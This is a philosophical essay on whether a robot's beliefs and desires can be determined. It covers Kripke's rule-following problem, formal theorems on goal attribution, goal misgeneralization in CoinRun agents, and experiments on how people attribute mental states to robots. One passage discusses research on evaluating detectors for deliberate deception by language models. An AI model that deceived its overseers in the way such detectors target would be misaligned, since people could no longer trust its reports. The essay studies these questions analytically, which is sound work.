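Another reader, Wei Dai, raised a problem that better engineering would not remove. He imagined a robot that behaves like Alexander's but models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and has a goal defined in terms of that model. The robot predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and it counts blue cells as bad. Since the world is not a grid of coloured cells, Dai asked what this robot actually wants. One reply was that it wants to do whatever leaves the fewest blue cells according to its model, which probably corresponds to no coherent goal about the real world. Another was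 that if nothing in the goal requires the grid to match reality, changing the camera would serve the goal as well as firing the laser. A third commenter saw no reason to be bothered that the robot's true preferences are underdetermined. He argued that people can be asked what they really want, but this robot has nothing that could consider the question.

The planning robot described earlier, which keeps a list of the objects on the table, has the same weakness. If every entry must be marked either "standing" or "lying", the robot has to mark the bowl as one or the other. Even though the robot's goal is definite about entries in the list, it may not be definite about bowls.

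### Kripke's argument about machines

Alexander's argument depends on unusual surroundings. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that a machine's behaviour doesn't show which rule it follows even when nothing unusual has happened. His main example compares addition with "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 in all other cases. If a computer has only worked with numbers below 57, its answers fit both addition and quus. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, explains that if someone then enters 68 + 57, we can't tell from the computer's behaviour alone whether it is working correctly or malfunctioning, whichever of 125 or 5 it prints. That depends on whether it should be adding or "quadding".

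The upright robot can face the same problem. Its rule might be to raise every fallen bottle, or to raise only those up to 40 centimetres long. If it has met only short bottles, its behaviour so far fits both rules. If it then tries to lift a 45-centimetre bottle, but the motor overheats and a safety switch cuts the power, the robot has failed under the first rule, while under the second the switch has correctly stopped it from lifting a long bottle.

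A natural reply is that the robot would have lifted the bottle if its motor had been working properly. Kripke answered this in a 1984 lecture, and Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, considers his answer the most important point in the discussion. To say that a motor isn't working properly is to say that it isn't doing what it should, so a physical object malfunctions only when considered as carrying out a particular program. An engineer can establish that the robot malfunctions as a raiser of all bottles and works correctly as a raiser of short ones, but she can't determine by measurement which of the two it is.

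Part of the difficulty is that "machine" can mean either an abstract program or a physical device. The device, unlike the program, can break and has limited memory. Burgess illustrates this with "nultiplication", a function that gives the product of two numbers if they are below some limit and zero otherwise. The limit is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, so no calculator will ever reach the cases where nultiplication and multiplication differ.

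Kripke took this contrast from Wittgenstein, who observed that when we use a drawing of a machine to show how it moves, we often forget that its parts can bend, break off or melt. Gandon (2019), in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, argues that Wittgenstein was thinking of mechanisms studied by the engineer Franz Reuleaux, such as cranks and sliders, rather than computers. The contrast applies to the robot's arm as much as to its program. An engineer can work out from a drawing where the gripper must go when the elbow turns, but if the arm is bent, the gripper will go somewhere else.

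Because the upright robot has a designer, the problem of the long bottle has a straightforward answer. Burgess notes that people overlook Kripke's problem when they talk about ordinary computers, because someone designed those machines to carry out particular programs. The second line of the robot's specification applies to any object lying on its side, whatever its length, so a robot that leaves the long bottle on its side has failed. Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes it true that the designer meant this rule and not its rival, since the challenge covers the contents of thoughts as well as the meanings of words (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022). Anyone who accepts that people mean something definite can still appeal to what the designer meant. But the designer had no intention about bowls, so nothing she meant makes it correct or incorrect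 for the robot to push at one.

Some philosophers think that the argument fails even for a machine without a designer. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, holds that a minor addition to the standard account of how a physical system computes a function avoids Kripke's criticisms without circularity. Followers of David Lewis appeal to distinctions that exist in nature independently of human interests. On their view, a machine whose behaviour fits both multiplication and nultiplication is multiplying, because multiplication is the more natural function. Burgess finds this incredible but admits that he has no argument against it.

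Even if Lewis's followers are right, their view may not help with the robot. Being wider than tall is a simpler physical property than having fallen over, so naturalness might favour reading B as being about wide objects, although nobody built the robot to look for those.

Burgess also does not see how Kripke's argument applies to theories that define a mental state by its causes and effects rather than by a program. The functional argument that the robot has beliefs relies on such a theory, so Kripke's argument does not directly refute it.

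### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Someone who says there is no telling what the robot wants may be claiming either underdetermination or indeterminacy. Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits several attributions, one of which may still be true. Indeterminacy means that no fact makes any one of them the correct one, so even someone who knew everything about the robot could not find the right answer.

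A visitor who has seen the robot only with tall bottles cannot tell whether it measures objects or compares them with stored outlines. The visitor's observations underdetermine the answer, but an engineer can find it by reading the program. Formal proofs also show that behaviour alone can leave a system's beliefs and desires underdetermined.

Kripke's point that past behaviour fits several rules likewise shows only that past behaviour doesn't determine which rule is being followed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, his sceptic goes further and concludes that no fact about a speaker's behavioural, mental or social life determines what she means by her words. A similar conclusion about the robot would require showing that its design, history and inner structure don't settle the matter either.

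The same gap can involve underdetermination in one robot and indeterminacy in another. In the case of the bottle at the edge of the table, one engineer gives the planner a penalty of 1 for every minute a bottle lies on its side and 50 for every bottle that falls to the floor. A visitor who sees the robot leave the bottle alone doesn't know why, but the two penalties explain it. Another engineer sets no penalties and makes the arm stop within two centimetres of the edge to protect the gripper. Her robot also leaves the bottle alone, but nothing in it weighs keeping a bottle upright against keeping it unbroken, so there may be no fact about which it wants more.

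A tie need not involve either problem. If the planner gives two fallen bottles the same priority and chooses between them at random, it is a definite fact that the robot does not prefer the left-hand one.

In the bowl case, whether B is about fallen objects or wide ones depends partly on what gives a state its content. If content comes from function, as Millikan holds, the history of the robot's model may settle the question, though an observer who didn't know that history couldn't tell which reading was right. Even the history may not settle it if every robot of that model has worked only with bottles, because the objects they lifted were both fallen and wide, and either reading would explain their success equally well. For Dennett, if both readings predict the robot's behaviour equally well and nothing about its function favours either, there is no further fact about which is correct.

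Pettit's remarks about the strangers on the beach give a reason not to resolve such cases by asking the designer what she would have written if she had thought of bowls. We can guess what such helpful people would have planned in other situations, but the guess doesn't reveal a plan that the group already had. Similarly, the designer may decide that the robot should ignore bowls, which would be a good reason to change its program. But her decision wouldn't show that the robot was acting against its own desires when it pushed at a bowl the week before.

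## How far behaviour can settle what a robot believes and wants

Suppose an observer knows what the upright robot would do in every situation, including those its specification leaves open. She still has to say which beliefs and desires explain that behaviour. A recent theorem implies that, whatever the robot does, some set of beliefs and desires will fit its behaviour.

### Attribution as optimality

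In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) offer a mathematical counterpart to Dennett's stance. They describe a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after any sequence of sensor readings and earlier actions. A policy is deterministic if every such probability is 0 or 1. The observer knows the policy but need not know the system's mechanism or what its designer wanted.

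The observer attributes beliefs and a goal to the robot by imagining an environment that receives the robot's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step the environment also signals success or failure, but the robot cannot detect this signal. How the environment responds to actions represents what the robot believes about the world, and the conditions for success represent what it wants. The imagined environment need not resemble the robot's actual room.

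The attribution is permissible if the robot's policy is optimal for the imagined environment. Let S(π, ε) be the probability that policy π succeeds at least once in environment ε. The observer may attribute ε to a robot with policy π if, for every other policy π′,

S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε)

An observer could naturally attribute to the upright robot an environment where lifting a fallen bottle usually makes it stand and success means every object is upright. But the definition also allows an environment in which success never occurs. All policies are then equally good, so the observer could attribute this environment to anything. A stricter test requires the policy to be uniquely optimal, meaning every other policy has a lower chance of success.

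The theorem is that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some environment, and that no randomised policy is. The second part follows from averaging. If a robot tosses a coin to decide between left and right, its chance of success is the average of the chances of a robot that goes left and one that goes right, so at least one of those two does at least as well as the coin-tosser.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves the first part by constructing the environment, which sends random sensor readings. At each step, the robot has a ¾ chance of success if it has so far done exactly what the chosen policy prescribes. Once it deviates, it can never succeed again. A robot that follows the policy has a (¼)ⁿ chance of not having succeeded after n steps. This chance shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the robot is certain to succeed eventually. A robot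 that follows any other policy might deviate before its first success and then never succeed.

The readings have to be random so that every possible reading can occur. If the imagined environment never produced the reading for a bowl, a robot could respond to bowls in any way without reducing its chance of success, so more than one policy would be optimal.

McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". A clockwork toy passes this behavioural test as easily as an animal does, so the test cannot identify agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

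### Eight completions of one specification

A specification might settle everything except three choices, each between two acts. The robot can try to raise the bowl or leave it alone. It can lift a bottle at the table's edge or leave it lying. When two bottles fall at equal distances, it can go to the left or the right one first. The specification then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 completions.

In one completion, the robot tries to raise the bowl, leaves the bottle at the edge and goes left. An observer might say that it takes the bowl for a fallen cup, wants to avoid breakages and prefers the left. For the completion with the opposite acts, she might say that it recognises the bowl, doesn't mind breakages and prefers the right. Where she can think of no such explanation, she can still use the one from the theorem and say that the robot believes the three acts it performs are required and that any other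 act would end its chance of success.

A small calculation shows how this attribution singles out one completion. Suppose that each step brings one of four equally likely readings, an ordinary fallen bottle or one of the three gaps, and that the robot responds at the next step. The chosen completion is certain to succeed eventually. Let f be the probability that a rival which differs only over the bowl never succeeds. The first step fails with probability ¼. If the reading is not a bowl, which has probability ¾, the rival is back where it started. If it is a bowl, the rival makes the wrong move at the next step, which still has a ¼ chance of failing, and after that success is impossible. So

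f = ¼(¾f + ¼ × ¼), which gives f = 1/52

A rival that differs in all three gaps has a 1/20 probability of never succeeding. The observer can build a similar environment for each of the other seven completions. So even if some set of beliefs and a goal would make an act rational, that is no reason to expect the robot to perform it in a gap.

Requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly over time doesn't settle what the robot believes and wants either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for an environment, it remains optimal after any possible sequence of readings and actions, provided the observer updates the environment by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, and assumes that success has not yet occurred. The robot cannot tell whether it has succeeded, but if it has, nothing it does next matters, so it should act as if it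 has not. The result applies to the contrived environments as well as the natural ones.

McGregor and colleagues suspect that memory limits could help distinguish better attributions of beliefs and desires from worse ones, which their framework cannot yet do. In a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver must take the second of a motorway's identical exits but cannot remember whether he has passed one. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest when p is ½. Choosing at random in this way is the only best strategy for a driver without memory, and the beliefs attributed to a driver who follows it do not update in the usual way. McGregor and colleagues also doubt that it is ever useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by a belief that it must act exactly as it does.

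### Weighing a goal against a mechanism

An observer could instead ask whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a mechanical description does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, answer this with probabilities. They describe a device by its output for each input, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional errors. The observer gives each device and each goal a prior probability and works out how likely each makes the observed behaviour. If she starts with even odds between the two kinds of description, then

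P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the possible goals, weighted by their prior probabilities, and M_d is the corresponding average over devices. Orseau and colleagues think the thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo would mostly be a long list of numbers, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state.

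One test of the method used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. In the agent descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle simply turned at each wall, the device description predicted its path better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

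In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to another. The device description came out more probable if the observer assumed that an agent keeps the same goal, but the agent description did if she allowed occasional changes of goal. The movements were the same in both analyses, so the result depended on which hypotheses she considered. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

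McGregor and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to this approach, because any deterministic device is also an optimal agent for some goal. One answer is to give contrived goals low prior probabilities. A goal that prescribes every movement takes about as long to describe as the device itself, whereas "reach the magenta balloon" is short.

Low priors for contrived goals don't settle which of two simple goals the upright robot has. Let G₁ be the goal that every object stands upright and G₂ the goal that no object is wider than it is high. By Bayes' rule,

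P(G₁ | behaviour) / P(G₂ | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | G₁) / P(behaviour | G₂)] × [P(G₁) / P(G₂)]

On a table that holds only tall bottles, both goals predict the same behaviour, so the first ratio on the right is 1. The observer's odds will not change however many bottles she sees the robot raise. If it then tries to raise a bowl, that favours G₂ only to the extent that she thinks the robot is unlikely to mistake a bowl for a fallen cup.

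### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea that a goal should help predict behaviour into a score. Given a goal, they predict that the system will choose an action with a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is how well the action is expected to serve the goal. A high β means that the system nearly always chooses the best action, and a β of zero means that it chooses at random. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

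max over β of E[log p_β(action)] − log(1/n)

The first term measures how well the goal predicts the system's actions, using the β that predicts them best. The second subtracts the score that guessing would get.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and so does one that always goes away from it, because β can be negative.

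This measure has the same difficulty as the theorem. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the goal can be to perform the policy's own actions. They therefore consider only goals about chosen features of the world, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. An observer of the upright robot could likewise consider only goals about how objects end up on the table. This would exclude a desire to make exactly the movements the robot makes, but it would not exclude G₁ or G₂, since both are about objects on the table.

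The measure can also favour a narrower goal than the one the system was built for. In a grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues increased the number of squares that counted as the goal and computed the best policy each time. As the task became easier, the policy's score for the official goal fell, because doing well was weaker evidence of pursuing it. But the score for the best-fitting goal of any kind stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better.

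The score also depends on which situations the system encounters. If one in a thousand objects the robot sees is a bowl, its treatment of bowls will barely affect the score, even though that is what distinguishes the two goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals may be the ones that keep predicting its behaviour when its situation changes.

### Separating goals from errors

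When the robot pushes at the bowl, its behaviour doesn't show whether its belief is false or its desire is odd. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that many more explanations of this kind fit the same behaviour. The paper is about machines that try to learn people's preferences by watching them, but the mathematics also applies to the robot.

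An agent can be modelled as a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour, including any errors. The two are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, there is a compatible planner, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward. Knowing the whole policy is therefore not enough to rule out any desire.

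One would expect a preference for simple explanations to help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three explanations that are almost as short as any compatible explanation could be. Applied to the robot, they are:

- The robot wants nothing, and its planner produces its actual behaviour whatever it wants.
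- The robot wants, at each moment, to do exactly what it does, and it chooses the action it wants most.
- The robot wants, at each moment, not to do what it does, and it chooses the action it wants least.

The proof starts with any program that produces a compatible pair (p, R). Adding a few instructions that apply p to R makes it produce the policy, and a few more turn the policy into any of the three explanations. So none of the three can be much longer than the true explanation.

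Reversing an explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If the robot's behaviour fits with a desire for upright bottles and a competent planner, it fits just as well with a desire for fallen bottles and a planner that always does the worst thing for that desire.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that a sensible explanation of a person is much more complex than the three above, because it has to include many particular biases. This argument is less convincing for the upright robot, because an explanation that gives it a desire for upright objects and a competent planner may be about as short as any description of what it does. But the reversed explanation is just as short, so simplicity still doesn't show whether the robot wants bottles up or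 down.

An explanation's length depends on the programming language it is written in, so someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few instructions. Choosing a language to favour the sensible explanation would mean deciding beforehand which explanation is sensible.

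They propose adding what they call normative assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but people must share some of them, because they routinely agree about what others want. Dennett's decision to treat a system as rational is one such assumption, and it rules out interpreting a robot as always doing the worst thing for its desires. An engineer makes a similar assumption when she reads a program that minimises the number of fallen bottles and concludes that the robot is trying to avoid them. She could also describe the same program as a desire for fallen bottles combined with a planner that always acts against that desire.

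In the case of the bowl, the robot would be roughly rational whether it made one mistake about an unfamiliar object or accurately pursued a slightly odd desire, so assuming that it is rational doesn't settle which explanation is right. Choosing between them requires a more specific assumption, for example that a robot built to raise bottles is more likely to misjudge a bowl than to care about its proportions.

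### The coin at the end of the level

Some early experiments with small neural networks accidentally produced this kind of ambiguity through training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

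Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They still played competently, so they had not simply broken down in an unfamiliar situation.

The training examples here serve as the specification. They show what to do when the coin is at the end of a level, but not when it is elsewhere. "Get the coin" and "go right" are two ways to complete that specification, and the agents had learned the second. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers' reward rule did cover a coin in the middle of a level, and only the examples left that case out.

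The agents may have run to the end because they were trying to move right or because they were trying to reach the tall wall there. Both goals fitted the first test, but further experiments supported moving right. As in Kripke's rule-following problem, a new case ruled out one reading, but others still fitted.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much better at going for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area in training.

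Counting how often the agents got the coin would have been a poor way to find out what they wanted, because a character that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent, which kept learning in the test levels without rewards there, turned back for the coin where the standard agent got stuck.

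A second maze is closer to the case of the bowl. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of the 102 trials they counted. The agent clearly tended to follow colour over shape, but nothing in its training made either choice correct. Its behaviour shows what it would do in the new maze, but leaves open whether it had wanted yellow things all along or had wanted a yellow line and took the gem as the nearest substitute.

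### Looking inside

Looking inside a system can rule out explanations that its behaviour leaves open. The planning robot described earlier keeps a list of objects and stores its goal separately. Nothing in it represents a world where one wrong move ends all chance of success. Carruthers requires beliefs to be real states inside a creature, so on his view the robot does not believe it is in such a world, even though its policy would be optimal if it were.

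Inspection can also separate a false belief from an odd desire, even when the two could produce exactly the same movements. Suppose the robot pushes at the bowl, and an engineer checks its list and its goal. If the list contains the entry "cup, lying", the robot uses the same entry for real cups, and its goal is to have all cups standing, it has probably mistaken the bowl for a cup. If the entry is "bowl, rim up" and the goal covers anything wider than it is high, the robot has classified the bowl correctly and is pursuing an unexpected goal.

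Nobody has labelled which parts of a trained network are beliefs and which are desires. Langosco and colleagues' agents had one component that chose moves, the actor, and another that estimated future reward, the critic. In CoinRun, where the agents were trained to reach a coin, the two components learned different substitutes for it. The critic learned to value a location, but the actor did not. The actor moved the character, which is a reason to treat its goal as the agent's, but the critic's estimates had guided the actor's training. Inspection therefore showed that the agent might have no single goal.

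*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a measure that keeps the intentional stance but examines the inside of a policy as well as its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues thought that reverse-engineering a network might reveal which features of the world it pursues, and that this might hold up better in new situations than a behavioural score, but in 2024 they still considered behavioural methods more practical.

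Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, identify a problem for methods that examine a system's internals. To test a detector for deliberate deception by a language model, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive, which requires knowing what the model believes and is trying to do. Smith and colleagues think this is difficult to establish at best, and that current models' beliefs and aims may be underdetermined.

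They recommend varying the situation to see what a behaviour depends on. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. An engineer could let the upright robot feel the bowl with its gripper. If it then stops pushing, it had probably misjudged the bowl by sight.

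The problem of labelled examples also arises when an engineer searches the robot's memory for its beliefs. If she finds a pattern that appears whenever a bottle has fallen, her examples can't show whether the pattern is about fallen objects or wide ones.

More inspection helps only if the robot contains something that distinguishes the two, such as separate records for an object's kind and its proportions. The program that only compares an object's width with its height keeps no such records.

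## How people attribute beliefs and desires to robots

Most people who meet a robot cannot read its program, so a visitor who watches the upright robot push at a bowl has to explain its behavior from what she sees and what she assumes about robots.

Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, separate four questions that researchers in this field often run together:

- Do robots have minds?
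- Do people think that robots have minds?
- Which mental states do people ascribe to robots?
- Does ascribing these states help people predict what robots will do?

Someone watching a cartoon may say that Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks for stealing his popcorn, without believing that a drawing has feelings. People can talk about robots the same way, so experiments on how people talk don't settle whether robots have beliefs and desires.

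### Mental and mechanical descriptions

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 Italian speakers 34 picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. Each story had three photographs and a slider with a sentence at either end, one describing iCub's behaviour in mental terms and the other in mechanical terms. In one story, iCub leans forward during a card game while its opponent looks away. Participants could move the slider towards the explanation that iCub was trying to cheat or the explanation that it had briefly lost its balance.

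Marchesi and colleagues found an average answer of 40.73 on a scale from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental). This differs significantly from 0, but such a result is easy to get because any answer above 0 raises the average. The spread of answers is more informative. Among the 89 people unfamiliar with robots, 62 had personal averages below 50 and 27 had averages above it. Single answers tended to fall near one end of the scale or the other, so the overall average mostly reflects a mixture of mental and mechanical choices.

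The averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that it made no difference whether iCub was alone or with people, because answers to stories with the same number of people did not group together statistically. But their published averages come to about 50 for the 13 stories with people and about 35 for the 21 without. The sentences also varied from story to story, so the presence of people may not be the cause, but the overall figure may not apply to a robot that works alone with bottles.

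People can describe a robot in mental terms even if it has no face. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) discusses a 2007 experiment in which Terada and colleagues explained Dennett's three stances to participants and let them choose one for a motorised wheelchair. Participants preferred the intentional stance when the chair reacted to events rather than moving in a regular cycle.

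Studies that use sliders and menus limit people to the descriptions that researchers offer. In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, De Graaf and Malle (2019) examined how people explain what robots do. In Malle's theory of explanation, people explain intentional actions with reasons and unintentional events with mere causes. A reason need not contain a mental verb, so "It went left because a bottle was down" can give the same reason as "It went left because it believed a bottle was down." In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf (2023) write that the evidence suggests people spontaneously explain robots with the same conceptual tools they use for one another.

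However, the wording of a question can change the answer. Thellman and Ziemke cite a study in which people, given the choice, preferred to say that a robot had "identified" the location of a box rather than that it "knew" where the box was.

Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 empirical studies. People attributed mental states more readily to robots than to computers, and most readily to humans, though socially interactive behaviour seemed to affect this pattern. The review also found conflicts between people's reports and their behaviour or brain activity. In a 2012 experiment by Chaminade and colleagues, for example, people played rock, paper, scissors against a human, a humanoid robot that supposedly had a strategy, and a random number generator. Two brain areas, the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, responded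 only to the human opponent. The researchers concluded that people had not taken the intentional stance towards the robot, but later studies have partly revised their results.

### Guessing what a robot can perceive

An observer needs some idea of what a robot's sensors can register to say what it believes about a room. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke (2021) argue that this is a serious problem for social robotics because most people who deal with robots don't understand how robots perceive. Their 2019 paper describes a person on a busy street with three robots. One detects objects behind walls, another cannot see through glass, and the third has roughly human senses. All three could be in the same place and have different beliefs about where the person is.

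A visitor who guesses wrong about the robot's sensors may attribute the wrong desire to it as well as the wrong belief. With two eyes, she can tell that the life-size photograph of a fallen bottle at the back of the table is a flat card, and she may assume that the robot can too. When the robot tries to lift the card, she may conclude that it wants to move cards. If she knew that its single camera receives the same image from the card as from a bottle, she would more likely say that it wanted the bottle upright and had made a mistake. She would at least not attribute to the robot a belief that depends on a difference it cannot detect.

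People can also make the opposite mistake. If the robot's scanner can't detect clear glass, a visitor who sees the robot roll past a glass bottle may think it doesn't care about glass bottles.

In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) tested how people handle this problem in four experiments with 155 participants. In the first, 60 people watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, facing two baskets. Someone put a ball in one basket, drew a curtain in front of Pepper and silently moved the ball to the other. An experimenter then asked Pepper where the ball was, and an eye tracker recorded which of Pepper's arms the viewer looked at before Pepper pointed.

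When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at an arm in time expected Pepper to point to the old location, apparently assuming that it, like a person, could not see through cloth. When the curtain was transparent, 4 of 10 expected this, which is close to chance. These numbers are small because only about 38 per cent of viewers looked at either arm in time on a typical trial. Thellman and Ziemke acknowledge that they could have missed a modest effect in the transparent condition.

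The second experiment used an opaque curtain and baskets that made distinctive sounds. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that all eight people who looked in time assumed that Pepper had heard the ball move. But they report that these people looked at the arm that the experiment's design links with Pepper not having heard it, so this result is uncertain.

In another experiment, the researchers told some people what the robot could perceive, for instance that it could see through things humans can't. These people made correct predictions in 24 of 38 cases, compared with 16 of 36 for people who weren't told. The difference was not statistically significant overall, though it was for the opaque curtain. Thellman and Ziemke infer that verbal information may be of limited help, but the experiment included too few predictions to rule out a large benefit.

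### When the robot does something unexpected

When a robot acts unexpectedly, an observer who has said that it wants something can keep that desire and attribute a false belief to the robot, attribute a different desire, or stop talking about beliefs and desires and explain how the machine works. None of these experiments directly tests which response people choose.

The remaining curtain experiment comes closest. Viewers watched five trials in which Pepper did not behave as its resemblance to a person might suggest. It found the ball despite the opaque curtain, or failed to find it despite the transparent one. Viewers' predictions were correct in 26 per cent of cases on the first trial, 64 per cent on the second, and between 69 and 75 per cent on the last three.

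Thellman and Ziemke take this to mean that people revised their assumptions about what the robot could see. If so, the viewers kept describing Pepper in mental terms and changed the beliefs they attributed to it. But viewers could do equally well without considering Pepper's beliefs. Those who saw the opaque curtain could learn that Pepper always points to the ball, and those who saw the transparent one could learn that it always picks the wrong basket.

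In a 2017 study by Thellman and colleagues, which Marchesi and colleagues summarise, people read about successes and failures by a human or a humanoid robot, such as making a fantastic cake or burning one. They rated how intentional the behaviour was and how plausible they found seven kinds of explanation. The ratings for humans and robots were very similar, although people were less confident about the robots. This suggests that people will explain robots' behaviour in mental terms even when some of the outcomes are bad. It doesn't show whether someone who had explained a robot's earlier success by a desire would stop attributing that desire to it after a failure.

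A switch to mechanical language would also be hard to interpret. On Malle's account, people explain human accidents by causes too, so a visitor who says that the robot dropped the bottle because its gripper slipped may still think that the robot wanted the bottle upright. Failure can even prompt mental language. Marchesi and colleagues suggest that someone may treat a phone as a designed device when it beeps, but ask "why are you so stupid?" when its voice assistant gives a wrong answer.

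A direct test could show people the upright robot raising twenty bottles and then pushing at a bowl. The researchers would ask people to explain the robot's behavior before and after the bowl appeared, and then to predict what it would do once its gripper had sensed the bowl's shape. People who thought the robot had mistaken the bowl for a fallen cup might expect it to stop. People who thought it wanted everything to be taller than it is wide would expect it to continue, as would those who thought it was applying a measuring rule that ignored touch. Because the last two groups would make the same prediction, the researchers would need the explanations to tell them apart.

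### Expecting a robot to act rationally

Datteri argues that many of these studies examine only half of the intentional stance, because they test whether people attribute beliefs and desires to a robot but not whether people expect the robot to act rationally on them. People can attribute beliefs and desires to a robot without expecting it to act rationally.

Datteri gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner with a low battery. Two observers say that it wants to recharge and believes that its docking station is in the kitchen. The first expects it to do whatever is most rational given that belief and desire. The second relies on the rule that the robot turns towards a room when it wants to recharge and believes the station is there. Both expect it to turn towards the kitchen. But the second could also add rules without asking whether the behaviour they describe is rational, such as a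 rule that the robot sometimes makes a full turn and stops.

The difference would show if a cup stood between the upright robot and a fallen bottle. An observer who expected the robot to act rationally would predict that it would go round the cup. Another might say just as sincerely that the robot wants the bottle upright and believes it has fallen, but still expect the robot to drive straight into the cup because she thinks it always heads for whatever it wants. Datteri suggests calling the second observer's approach a "mentalistic design stance". He thinks ordinary people may well take it, since they know that robots are machines, but says researchers would need to test this.

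People can also expect rational behaviour without attributing mental states. In rational analysis, a method named by the psychologist John Anderson, a researcher specifies a system's goal, environment and computational limits, and works out the best behaviour under those conditions. The method does not describe how the system arrives at that behaviour. On this approach, a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room within a temperature range without wanting anything.

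Datteri adds that Dennett deliberately left rationality undefined, so two people who take the intentional stance can still make different predictions. This is especially likely in a gap. A researcher who learns that a visitor takes the intentional stance towards the upright robot still knows little about what the visitor expects it to do with a bowl.

### What the answers show

People can also describe a robot in mental terms without believing the description is true. In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (2025), Datteri observes that many studies examine what people attribute to robots, but few set out to examine whether people believe that robots' minds exist. One possible explanation he gives is that, on one reading of Dennett, this belief doesn't matter for prediction. Two people who attribute the same states to a robot will predict the same behaviour even if only one of them thinks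 the states are real. Reading Dennett as saying that the states are merely useful fictions fits poorly with his 1981 claim that any well-predicted system is a believer in the fullest sense, but people can still treat a robot's states as useful fictions.

A person's slider rating doesn't establish whether she believes the robot has mental states. Someone who chooses "iCub likes round objects" over "iCub categorises objects by their shape" may believe that iCub has likes, or may just find this a convenient way to describe the photographs. She may also be trying to please the experimenter. Another person may believe that the robot has a mind but hide this for fear of looking naive.

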